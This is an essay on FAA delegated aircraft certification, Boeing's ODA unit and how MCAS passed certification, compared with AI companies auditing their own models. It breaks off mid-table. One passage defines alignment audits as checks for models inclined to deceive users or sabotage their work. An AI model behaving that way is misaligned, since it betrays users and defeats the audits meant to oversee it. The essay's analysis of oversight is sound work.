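# Delegated aircraft certification, the Boeing 737 MAX, and AI companies that audit their own models

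## Certification, delegation and alignment audits: the basic ideas

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, had certified the design in March 2017. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf had done part of the certification work.

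In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, blames Boeing's engineering and management as well as the FAA's oversight. It found that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could not act fully independently of the company. AI companies also employ people to examine their own products for dangers. Judging whether those people are in the same position as Boeing's requires a few terms from aviation.

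### The three approvals

An airliner needs three approvals from the FAA before it carries passengers. The type certificate covers the design, meaning the drawings, specifications, dimensions, materials and processes that define the model. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2005), the order that sets out the procedure, calls this certificate the foundation for the other two. A manufacturer that changes an existing design can often apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one, and the examination then concentrates on the changes. The 737 MAX took this route, building on a design first certified in 1967. According to the FAA, the work took about five years, and amended certificates typically take three to five years, compared with five to nine for an entirely new type.

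The production certificate permits the manufacturer to build duplicates of the approved design. The FAA's *Production Certificates* lists an audit of the manufacturer's quality system among the steps before the agency grants the certificate.

The airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft and certifies that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The FAA (2026) describes the certificate as the last stage of production.

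A design error affects every aircraft built to that design, while an assembly error may affect only one. MCAS was part of the design, so the type certificate covered it. The authority that the FAA returned to Boeing in July 2026 concerns airworthiness certificates. The phrase "Boeing certifies its own aircraft" can refer to either kind of certificate.

### Showing compliance and finding it

To get a type certificate, an applicant must show that the design complies with the rules, and the authority must find that it does. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires the applicant to make the necessary tests and inspections, tell the FAA how it has shown compliance, and provide a statement certifying that it has complied. Before issuing the certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the requirements,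 or that other features make up for any shortfall by providing an equivalent level of safety. It must also find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe.

In its 2005 order, the FAA separates generating data from both of these activities. Its example is a part that a helicopter maker has already used in one certified model. If the maker wants to use the same part in a new helicopter, the old test data remain valid as data. But the maker still has to argue that they prove the new helicopter complies, and the FAA still has to decide whether to accept that argument.

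The emergency evacuation rule is an easy example to understand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency evacuation* requires that, in an aeroplane with more than 44 passenger seats, a full load of passengers and crew can get from the cabin to the ground within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. The FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), a guide for manufacturers and certification engineers, describes how to run a full-scale test. The manufacturer writes a plan covering the location, cabin layout and crew training, and the FAA reviews it, asks for any changes and approves it. The manufacturer then runs the evacuation while FAA observers watch from the points inside the cabin where problems seem most likely and from outside each exit in use.

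If the manufacturer has asked for 440 seats and only 420 passengers reach the ground in time, the demonstration has failed. The FAA may still allow a capacity of up to 420 after studying the manufacturer's documents and video, depending mainly on why the demonstration fell short. Everything the manufacturer did, including handing over the video, is part of the showing. The FAA's decision about what capacity the result supports is the finding, and it takes judgement even though the test is timed.

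Many other rules can't be checked with a timed test. A manufacturer may rely largely on engineering analysis to show compliance, and the FAA keeps no list of acceptable methods for it. Someone acting for the FAA has to decide whether the data are accurate, whether they apply, and whether the analysis respects the assumptions of the problem. A checker who is worried about the delivery schedule could be slightly too lenient in these judgments without anyone else noticing, and perhaps without realizing it.

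After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as an indictment of the regulations, since a compliant type of aeroplane had crashed twice in under five months. That is a fair inference about the system as a whole, but the regulations also required a separate finding that nothing made the aircraft unsafe. Somebody had to judge the safety of the result as well as its compliance with each technical requirement.

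### Delegation

Delegation means that an authority hands part of its own task of examining and making findings to a person or organisation outside it. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains that federal law lets the agency delegate matters related to issuing certificates, and the examination, testing and inspection behind them, to "a qualified private person". The applicant still has the duty to show compliance.

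The FAA admits in its 2005 order that delegation "often makes discussions of FAA duties ambiguous". It therefore adopts the convention that an authorised designee may perform any duty the order assigns to the FAA, unless otherwise specified. As a result, a reader can't tell from the sentence "the FAA finds compliance" whether a civil servant or a manufacturer's engineer made the finding.

Boeing works under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, through which a company may perform certification functions on the FAA's behalf. The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* calls the company the ODA holder and calls the identifiable group within it that performs those functions the ODA unit. During the MAX years, the unit's members were called authorized representatives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration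 Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers*, manufacturers this way do some of the work for type and production certificates and most of the work for airworthiness certificates.

The FAA defends delegation on grounds of expertise and resources. In the Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019), Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, estimates that the FAA would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the work that company designees do. The agency was under attack for delegating too much, so his estimate deserves some caution. Still, the FAA reported just over 1,300 staff in its entire Aircraft Certification Service in July 2025, so even a much smaller increase would make it a different kind of agency.

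### Who employs, who appoints, who gets the answer

People often describe delegation as self-certification, internal quality control, or a kind of audit. Three questions help to tell these apart: who employs the checker, who appoints them, and who they answer to.

| Arrangement | Who employs the checker | Who appoints the checker | To whom the checker answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation under an ODA | The company | The company, by a procedure that the FAA approves; since 2022 the FAA must also approve each new member | The FAA for the finding, the company as employer |
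| Self-certification | The company | The company | The company, whose own declaration is final |
| Internal quality control | The company | The company | The company's management |
| Third-party audit | An outside organisation | Often the company under audit | The outside organisation, and those who rely on its report |

The FAA's role in appointing ODA unit members has grown since the MAX. The ODA rule leaves the appointment procedure to a manual that the company writes and the FAA approves. Since 1 January 2022, the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* has also applied to companies that design aircraft. The company still chooses candidates from its own staff, contractors and consultants or from its suppliers' employees, but the FAA has 30 days to accept or reject each one and may later withdraw its approval for any reason it considers appropriate.

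An authorized representative makes findings for the FAA but still depends on Boeing for salary, promotion and the next assignment. The FAA describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. That description can be formally accurate, but representatives' duty to the FAA can conflict with their position as Boeing employees when an honest finding would delay an aircraft.

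Under self-certification, a company declares that its product meets the standard and can then sell it without a separate finding of compliance. The Associated Press applied the label to the FAA's arrangement in March 2019. The agency rejects it. In *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, Elwell (2019) told a House subcommittee that delegation "is not self-certification" because the FAA retains strict oversight authority. Elwell had the stronger legal case. An applicant's signature does not produce a type certificate, and a representative's finding counts only because the FAA has authorised it and can withdraw that authority. But the label persists because, under delegation, the people who show compliance and the people who make the finding can be paid by the same company.

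All three questions have the same answers for internal quality control as for self-certification, but the company uses the result differently. A factory inspector who rejects a badly drilled panel is telling the company something it wants to know. The inspection doesn't permit anything, and an outside authority may still have to give its approval. A company can also apply internal control to delegated work. Each ODA holder must periodically audit its own ODA unit, so at Boeing one group of employees checks a second group, which is checking the work of a third.

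In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose third-party audits for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. By their definition, outsiders with secure access to non-public information would verify a company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. These auditors can still have a financial conflict of interest, because the company under audit often pays them. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

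### Alignment audits and in-house auditors

An alignment audit examines whether an AI model has harmful aims or tendencies, such as a readiness to deceive its users or sabotage the work they give it. It concerns what a model is inclined to do, which can differ greatly from what it is able to do. Companies usually conduct the audit before they release a model and report the results in a system card, the document that describes their tests. Brundage and colleagues envision much broader audits that would also cover deliberate misuse, the theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction. These audits would examine the whole company as well as individual models.

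An in-house auditor is an employee of an AI company who audits that company's models. The company appoints the auditor and receives the findings, so in aviation terms the job resembles internal quality control. An authorized representative, by definition, makes judgements on behalf of a public authority, and an in-house auditor does not. However, where no outside body has to approve a release, the in-house audit may be the last check before the public gets the model, and the company's verdict then serves as self-certification.

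Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. Boeing's case is unusually well documented. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure alone received an estimated 600,000 pages of documents from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. We can therefore study in some detail what keeps an examiner's judgement sound when the company being examined pays the examiner, the question that aviation and AI share.

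American aviation law has had safeguards for delegated certification since 2005, before the 737 MAX existed. Under the ODA rule in the eCFR, the company must give the members of its unit enough authority to do their work, and must ensure that no conflicting duties or other interference affect that work. The FAA may inspect the company's facilities and records at any time, and may suspend or end the authorisation for any reason. Boeing's representatives worked under all of these provisions throughout the certification of the MAX.

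## How delegation moved from individuals to companies, 1920s to 2017

The ODA rule replaced arrangements that had built up over almost eighty years. The US government has used private persons to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927, according to *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the document in which the FAA published the rule. In the 1940s the Civil Aeronautics Administration, the FAA's predecessor, set up standing programmes to appoint them. One created the designated engineering representative, an individual who approves engineering data on the government's behalf. Some of these representatives were independent consultants and others worked for a manufacturer, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

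Long before the 737 MAX, engineers commonly had a duty to the government while being paid by an aircraft maker. Later reforms changed who picked these engineers and how easily they could talk to the FAA.

Delegation to whole companies began in the 1950s, when the aircraft industry was expanding rapidly. To supplement its own limited resources, the government let makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers do certification work. In the 1960s it allowed airlines, repair stations and manufacturers with approved engineering staff to issue supplemental type certificates, which approve changes to an existing design. From 1978, airlines and repair stations could use their own data for major repairs without FAA approval. By May 2004, the FAA had 4,333 individual engineering and manufacturing designees and 135 delegated organisations, according to *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment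 and Oversight Approach* (2011), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department.

Congress had included the power to delegate in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, and that power is now in section 44702(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of certificates*. Under that section, anyone affected by a designee's decision may ask the FAA to reconsider it, and the agency may also do so on its own initiative.

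The statute left the choice of what to delegate almost entirely to the FAA until 2020, when Congress restricted the delegation of findings on safety-critical design features. During the consultation on the ODA rule, one commenter asked the agency to list the inherently governmental functions it could never delegate. The FAA declined, and the final rule allows it to delegate any function the statute permits.

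### How an ODA works

A company applying for an ODA tells the FAA which functions it wants to perform, what qualifies it to perform them, and where the ODA unit would sit in its organisation. It needs enough staff and facilities, and experience of both the work and the FAA's procedures. The organisation itself must have that experience, so a new company can't qualify by hiring experienced people. The FAA wants people who have already worked with one another and with the agency. Even a qualified applicant has no right to an authorisation. The FAA must also see a need for the delegation, and it considers whether it could supervise the company's work.

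The company submits a draft procedures manual with its application, and the FAA can't grant the authorisation until it has approved the manual. The manual lists the only functions that the unit may perform, describes each position and the knowledge it requires, and sets out how the company will appoint and train members, keep records, communicate with the FAA and audit itself. The company needs the FAA's approval for every change to the manual except certain minor ones. A breach of the manual can lead to a civil penalty. The DOT Office of Inspector General describes this as an important change from earlier schemes, under which most such breaches didn't violate the regulations.

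The company then appoints the unit. At least one member must be an administrator, who is responsible for making sure the unit follows the regulations and the manual. In an overview of the programme, the law firm Adams and Reese quotes the FAA's requirement that the administrator report to managers senior enough to protect the unit's work from undue pressure. Under the policy in force from 2009, the FAA took part in choosing members for the first two years, or less if the company showed it could manage alone. After that, the company chose them without needing the FAA's agreement.

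For each project, the company submits a certification plan that sets out how it will show compliance. The FAA reviews the plan and decides which items to retain and which to delegate. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA is meant to delegate designs that are well understood or low in risk and retain those that are safety-critical or novel. This requires somebody to recognise that a feature is critical or novel, often early in a project, when the FAA may know little about it. The division can also change later, as it did on the 737 MAX, when the FAA delegated items that it had first retained.

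An engineer in the unit might approve burn tests, which the FAA gives as an example of a limited and repetitive function. Other employees test the material and report the results, and the engineer makes a finding on whether the results meet the rule. For a type certificate, the company must keep the data and the record of the engineer's finding for as long as it holds the authorisation. No member of the unit may issue a certificate until the FAA has made every finding it reserved for itself.

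FAA engineers supervise this work mainly from a distance. The 2009 policy required one supervisory visit a year and a fuller technical audit every two years. Between visits the agency relies heavily on the company, which must audit its own unit, monitor problems with products it has approved, and notify the FAA of any condition that could make one unsafe. The company must also report within 48 hours any change that could affect its ability to meet the ODA rules.

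The FAA can remove a representative who performs badly or end a company's whole authorisation. A company that loses its ODA can't appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents, because the authorisation is a delegation, not a certificate. Removing an individual is harder in practice than the law suggests. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls such removals very rare. In one of the few examples it gives, a pilot examiner gave candidates the answers to their tests and skipped mandatory manoeuvres. The FAA ended the appointment, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision 18 months later.

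### What changed in 2005

Under the earlier schemes, the FAA approved each person who did delegated work, even at companies that already held delegated authority. Under the ODA rule, the FAA focused instead on how the company chose those people. The FAA called this a systems approach, meaning that it would supervise an organisation and its methods instead of individual employees. Boeing, the aircraft maker Piper and the Aerospace Industries Association objected to any FAA review of individual members, arguing that it contradicted the systems approach. The FAA kept the review for companies that still had to prove themselves, but said it intended to let experienced companies make appointments with minimal FAA involvement.

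The FAA also changed a definition in the draft rule that had described the members of the unit as working on the FAA's behalf. It removed this wording because it implied that the members were the designees, when the designee was the company. Yet in the same document, the FAA assured readers that designees, when they perform a delegated function, are "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them". This description makes sense for an individual engineer at Boeing but is hard to apply when the designee is Boeing itself.

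Boeing received its ODA in 2009, the year the FAA completed the move to the new system. The authorisation covers type certificates, supplemental type certificates, production certificates, and major repairs and alterations, according to the FAA's later study of the company, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

The reporting lines also changed. A designated engineering representative dealt regularly with a particular FAA official who supervised their work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in Boeing's ODA, managers and advisers relayed certification questions between about 1,500 authorized representatives and the FAA's technical experts. One purpose was to spare FAA engineers a stream of individual inquiries. According to an international team of regulators that examined the MAX certification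 in 2019, representatives could directly contact the FAA office supervising Boeing only on technical matters, to understand a documented method of compliance. Any other concern, such as whether a compliant design was really safe, had to go through Boeing's own management.

The 2005 rule did not require this buffer. It required companies to describe in their manuals how they would communicate with the FAA about the delegation, so Boeing and the agency could have kept their communication more direct. The FAA had also foreseen that employers might interfere. When Raytheon Aircraft and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) questioned why the rule's wording differed from that of an earlier FAA order, the FAA kept the new wording because it explicitly prohibited a company from interfering with its own unit. But a representative under pressure would have had to report it through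 the same company or bypass the normal channels.

A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times*, in remarks that the House committee repeats, that representatives under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. This is one person's recollection, and the old check had weaknesses. In one case that the committee describes, the FAA took more than three years from its first concerns about a designated engineering representative to decide not to renew the appointment. Still, the engineer's account of the incentives is plausible, because someone who owes an appointment to the FAA has more reason to worry about the FAA's opinion than someone who owes it to a manager at Boeing.

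### The case for delegation

The FAA's first argument is that it has never had enough people. In 2005 it cited a finding by Congress's auditors that its certification work had grown fivefold in fifty years, and said that the industry's needs were growing faster than its own resources. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, designees at one manufacturer made about 90 per cent of the compliance determinations for a new aircraft design. Elwell's later estimate of 10,000 extra employees may be too high, but the FAA would clearly have needed far more employees to do everything itself.

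Staff shortages justify delegation in general, but the added argument for using companies was that one organisation is easier to supervise than hundreds of separate people. The FAA expected the reform to improve safety as well as save money, because engineers would have fewer test results to review and could concentrate on the most critical matters. The number of individual designees fell from 4,333 in 2004 to 3,655 in November 2010, when 84 ODAs were in operation.

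The FAA expected small savings from the rule. It estimated that the industry would gain about $3.4 million a year, with total benefits of $24.9 million over ten years against costs of $12.3 million. No company had given the FAA figures for its own savings. The FAA also stated that approvals by delegated organisations had proved equal in quality to its own, but offered no measurements to support this. GAMA (2005), which represents makers of smaller aircraft, called the rule a "win-win situation" for the agency and the industry.

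Of the 36 parties that commented on the draft, 11 supported it and 14 opposed it. Opponents included United Airlines, which objected partly to the work of applying again for authority it already had, and two unions that represented FAA employees. Some commenters wanted the FAA to hire more inspectors, and one predicted that supervising systems would reduce specific technical oversight and, in time, safety. The FAA replied that the approach already worked at existing delegated companies, and that critics were exaggerating a few known problems in a very large programme.

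The FAA still holds to the efficiency argument after the MAX crashes. In October 2025 it issued a new edition of its staff instructions, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), an article by NATA, a trade association for aviation businesses, says the order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of ODAs, on the grounds that organisations are more efficient to manage.

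A second argument for delegation, which would apply even if the FAA had unlimited money, is that the people who build an aircraft know things about it that no outsider does. They have seen which tests gave strange results and which assumptions an analysis depends on, and much of this is never written down. The FAA's first delegation to companies, in the 1950s, was meant to use this knowledge.

The sociologist John Downer developed the point in *Trust and Technology* (2010), a study of how the FAA certifies new aircraft designs. Downer argues that judging a complex technology takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working closely with the technology and can't fully write down. Regulators who lack this knowledge can't settle the hardest technical questions by reading the manufacturer's reports more carefully, so they delegate those questions to engineers who have it and judge whether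 those engineers deserve trust.

Downer's argument explains why delegation continues after every scandal, and why a larger staff would not remove the need for it. It also makes the choice of representatives very important. If judging people is what a regulator can still do well, the ODA rule gave up much of the FAA's most effective form of oversight by letting companies choose their own representatives. The FAA could answer that it now judges the company instead of the engineer. That is reasonable only if the agency learns enough about a company to know when its choices are bad.

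The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticises Boeing's ODA but acknowledges that aviation authorities elsewhere delegate too. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency grants a design organisation approval to a company that has a sound system for controlling its own design work, which lets the company approve minor changes and repairs itself. The legal basis is different, since the European company uses its own privileges rather than acting as the authority's representative. The US Congress provided for a similar design organisation certificate in 2003, and the FAA cited this as evidence that Congress favoured supervising systems. However, the FAA would not let European approvals be used within an ODA unless the two authorities first agreed to it. Foreign practice suggests that the shortage of staff and knowledge is general, but it doesn't show how much work a regulator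 can safely delegate.

Finally, defenders of the system could point to its safety record. US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. Elwell repeated the figure to foreign regulators in May 2019, two months after the second MAX crash. Such a record would be hard to explain if delegation had regularly let dangerous designs into service.

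But the record measures the safety of American airlines, which also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. Many of the aircraft they flew were designed before ODA existed. The record also excludes both MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, even though the FAA had certified the design. The House committee argues that the long run of success made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

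### Warnings before the crashes

The DOT Office of Inspector General published its first audit of the ODA programme in June 2011, after Congressman Daniel Lipinski raised concerns that companies were choosing the FAA's representatives with little oversight. The auditors found no conflict with the law, but they found that the FAA knew too little about the people acting for it. Only three of the five FAA offices they visited checked a database of past performance before a company appointed someone, and no policy required the offices to track members' performance afterwards. A company's unit could therefore include an engineer whom the FAA had previously found unreliable.

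One unnamed manufacturer had promoted a former designated engineering representative to a management position in its ODA, although the FAA had recorded a consistent lack of integrity when evaluating this person and had advised that they should never represent the agency again. FAA engineers told the auditors that the company hoped eventually to put the same person in charge of the whole unit.

Another case involved a unit member who had found that an aircraft type complied with the fuel-system rules. FAA engineers believed that the member had ignored part of those rules to favour the manufacturer, and they insisted on the member's removal. The company disagreed. The member went on approving certification data for the FAA during nearly a year of discussions, after which the company temporarily suspended the member's authority. The FAA made the removal permanent only after the auditors' visit.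 This case counts against a strong reading of Downer's argument, since the FAA's engineers understood the technology well enough to see what they considered a violation. They also had the legal power to act, but they lacked a clear procedure for removing someone against a company's wishes.

The auditors also examined how the FAA chose which projects to review. In 2007 the FAA had introduced a computer system to rate each project's risk. Engineers reported that it tended to rate projects as low risk whatever they entered, even when a company had no experience with the kind of design involved. The FAA withdrew the system for revision in August 2009, so when ODA took full effect three months later, engineers had to rely on their own judgement to choose projects. In the findings of FAA audits from 2005 to 2008, the Inspector General identified 45 instances suggesting that the FAA had not examined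 a certification plan carefully in advance. In one, a manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had ever performed critical tests on a new engine component. These cases came from the schemes that preceded ODA, but the FAA kept similar methods of oversight in the new programme.

A more public warning came in January 2013, when the FAA grounded Boeing's new 787 after lithium batteries on two of the aircraft overheated and burned. The NTSB investigated one of the fires and concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery short circuit, and that the FAA had missed the omission during certification. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites the 787 as an earlier product of the ODA system, but accepts that delegation can't explain all of the plane's problems. Nobody died in the fires, so statistics on passenger deaths don't reflect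 them.

Meanwhile, Congress and the industry were pressing the FAA to certify products more efficiently. A 2012 law required the agency to work with industry on reforming its procedures. An FAA manager and a Boeing ODA official co-led the resulting committee, and after it reported, the FAA planned to improve and expand the ODA programme.

In October 2015, the DOT Office of Inspector General published another audit on the subject, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015). Representative Peter DeFazio, who later chaired the House committee during its MAX investigation, had requested it. The audit found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people it needed to oversee ODAs. Inspectors and engineers also lacked the guidance, tools and data to direct their work towards the greatest risks, and many of the faults they reported were minor,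 such as errors in paperwork. In a report to Congress, the FAA (2021) was still discussing the additional information it needed to calculate its staffing for ODA oversight. It had created a central office for the programme in 2019 because a 2018 law required one, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*.

Two months after that audit, in December 2015, Boeing and the FAA signed a settlement covering 13 enforcement investigations. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, most concerned Boeing's failure to correct known problems, to stop them from recurring, or to tell the FAA about them promptly. The problems ranged from millions of badly shaped fasteners to subcontractors falsifying certification records. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement over the next five years. The initial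 payment was less than 0.02 per cent of the company's gross profit from 2010 to 2015.

One clause dealt directly with Boeing's ODA, providing that the holders of its two most senior positions "will not advocate" for the company, to avoid potential conflicts of interest. According to the committee, the investigations had found that Boeing employees who should have represented the FAA were representing Boeing. The ODA rule had required Boeing to keep conflicting duties away from the unit's work since the company received its ODA in 2009, so the FAA was asking for a specific promise about an existing obligation. The clause covered only the top two officials and did not change who decided the pay and promotion of the representatives below them.

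The last warning came in February 2017, when three unions representing FAA engineers, safety specialists and other staff published their objections to a planned reorganisation of the agency's Aircraft Certification Service. They wrote that the office supervising Boeing concentrated on meeting the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. They said the plan would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent and rely more on audits after the FAA had approved a design.

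The unions had an interest in protecting their members' work, but their argument about timing doesn't depend on that interest. A check during certification can stop a bad design before anyone flies on it. An audit months or years later has to find the fault among thousands of completed findings, and by then airlines may be operating many of the aircraft. The unions thought such audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe feature. They also wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with a lot of money at stake will always make the right finding.

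The unions sent their dissent to the head of the Aircraft Certification Service. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 and put the reorganisation into effect in July.

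## How MCAS passed through delegated certification, 2011 to 2017

In 2011 Airbus had a new, more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it did not have time to design a competitor from scratch, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737 Next Generation, the 737 it was then selling. The new engines were too big to fit in the same position as the old ones. Boeing had designed the 737 to sit low to the ground in the 1960s, when passengers commonly boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted the bags in by hand. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the Next Generation's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with at least 28 on the 787. Boeing therefore mounted the MAX's engines further forward and higher up.

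This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the aircraft or wing). If that angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle of attack tended to push the nose up further. Test pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back during the wind-up turn, a high-speed manoeuvre that the FAA requires for certification. The FAA requires a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

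MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally move the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, which means balancing it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. They raise or lower the nose from moment to moment with the elevators, hinged surfaces at the stabiliser's rear edge. When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, and the aircraft was turning or pulling up hard enough to exceed a set g-force, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. In its original form, it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

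The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities led by a former NTSB chairman, reviewed the certification in 2019. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes MCAS as a use of the stabiliser that the regulations had not accounted for, because it changed the feel of the column instead of trimming the aircraft. The team concluded that Boeing first added MCAS mainly to meet the FAA's handling rules at high speed. When its members flew high-speed wind-up turns in a Boeing simulator with MCAS off, they noted nothing unsafe. Because this first version was largely a way to pass a test of how the controls felt, engineers could understandably have thought of it as minor.

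### One sensor

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS read only one at a time and switched sides from flight to flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down and keep doing so until the pilots worked out how to stop it.

These sensors sit on the outside of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of sensor damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. In at least 25 cases across the United States, Canada and Europe, the damage set off cockpit alerts or emergencies.

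Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker it makes for the US Air Force. The tanker's MCAS takes data from at least two sensors and moves the stabiliser only once each time it activates. It also has less power over the nose, and the pilots can stop it by pulling back on the column. These features made the tanker's MCAS easy to overcome, and the MAX's version lacked them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing engineers did not regard MCAS as "new or novel" on the MAX, partly because the tanker already had it.

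### How Boeing rated the danger

Whether one sensor was acceptable depended on how Boeing classified a failure. Certification engineers rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The House committee quotes FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, under which no single component's failure should have catastrophic results. The FAA's guidance for large aircraft sets out fail-safe design techniques, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review considers that Boeing missed an opportunity by not using them for MCAS.

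MCAS could fail by not working when the aircraft needed it, or by activating when it shouldn't. Boeing rated the loss of the function as minor and allowed it a probability of up to one in 1,000. The limit for a failure that Boeing rated hazardous, one step below catastrophic, was one in ten million.

Boeing met the stricter limit with the help of a second number. It assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which it can fly) only one-thousandth of the time. It then multiplied this by the probability *p* that the system would fail:

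10⁻³ × *p* ≤ 10⁻⁷, so *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴

The system could therefore fail once in 10,000, a thousand times as often as the limit seems to allow, and still pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard industry approach. In its view, the guidance from which Boeing took the figure of one in 1,000 was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for this kind of calculation.

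Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to deal with the fault. That rating did not require a second sensor or any other backup, whereas a catastrophic rating would have made a design that depended on one sensor very hard to defend. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this reliance on pilots departed from Boeing's own instructions for safe design, under which engineers should try to eliminate a hazard, or add features and warnings against it, before they rely on the crew.

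Another Boeing analysis examined combinations of failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working while the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic before MCAS existed, so it did not redo the analysis after adding MCAS. It never examined how a single false reading would affect an aircraft with MCAS. According to *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, a *Seattle Times* article in The Columbian on the Inspector General's timeline of the certification, Boeing accepted a potentially catastrophic sensor failure because it judged the event extremely remote. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, and the FAA never saw it.

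### Four seconds

Boeing assumed that a false activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the trim motor suddenly drives the stabiliser towards the end of its range. It also assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

The number came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot knows that a fault is coming and could correct it at once, so under the guidance the pilot waits before starting to recover. The delay is usually one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to have used this delay to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond correctly.

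The team found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second figure appears in an FAA document from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a later NASA study, active airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. Boeing had its own evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

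In Boeing's defence, the FAA accepted the assumption. The agency asked manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was less than one second, so a company that used the standard figures did not have to explain them. Boeing also based its estimate on a fault that pilots knew how to handle.

Besides moving the stabiliser, a false sensor reading can set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and make the airspeed and altitude displays wrong. The NTSB found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined how all these alerts together would affect pilots' recognition of the problem. The FAA was poorly equipped to notice this gap because it had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and Boeing had not listed MCAS among the systems to be checked against the rule on equipment that flight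 crews use.

### From 28 certification plans to 91

Boeing submitted its initial application in January 2012, according to a timeline compiled by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). That May, Boeing held a meeting to familiarise the FAA with the new aircraft. Only two lines of text in its 482 slides mentioned MCAS, Insurance Journal (2020) reports. Boeing presented the software as a minor modification of speed trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser automatically, and said that MCAS worked only at higher speeds. In 2013, Boeing employees decided to keep describing MCAS outside the company as an addition to speed trim.

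The FAA was supposed to keep novel and safety-critical work and delegate the rest, so its first impression of MCAS affected whether it would review the system itself. It also delegated more of the project over time.

| Date | Plans delegated to Boeing | Share | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Initially", no date given | Not stated; counts plans whose acceptance the FAA delegated | About 40% | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
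| Late 2013 | 28 of 87 | 32% | The Columbian |
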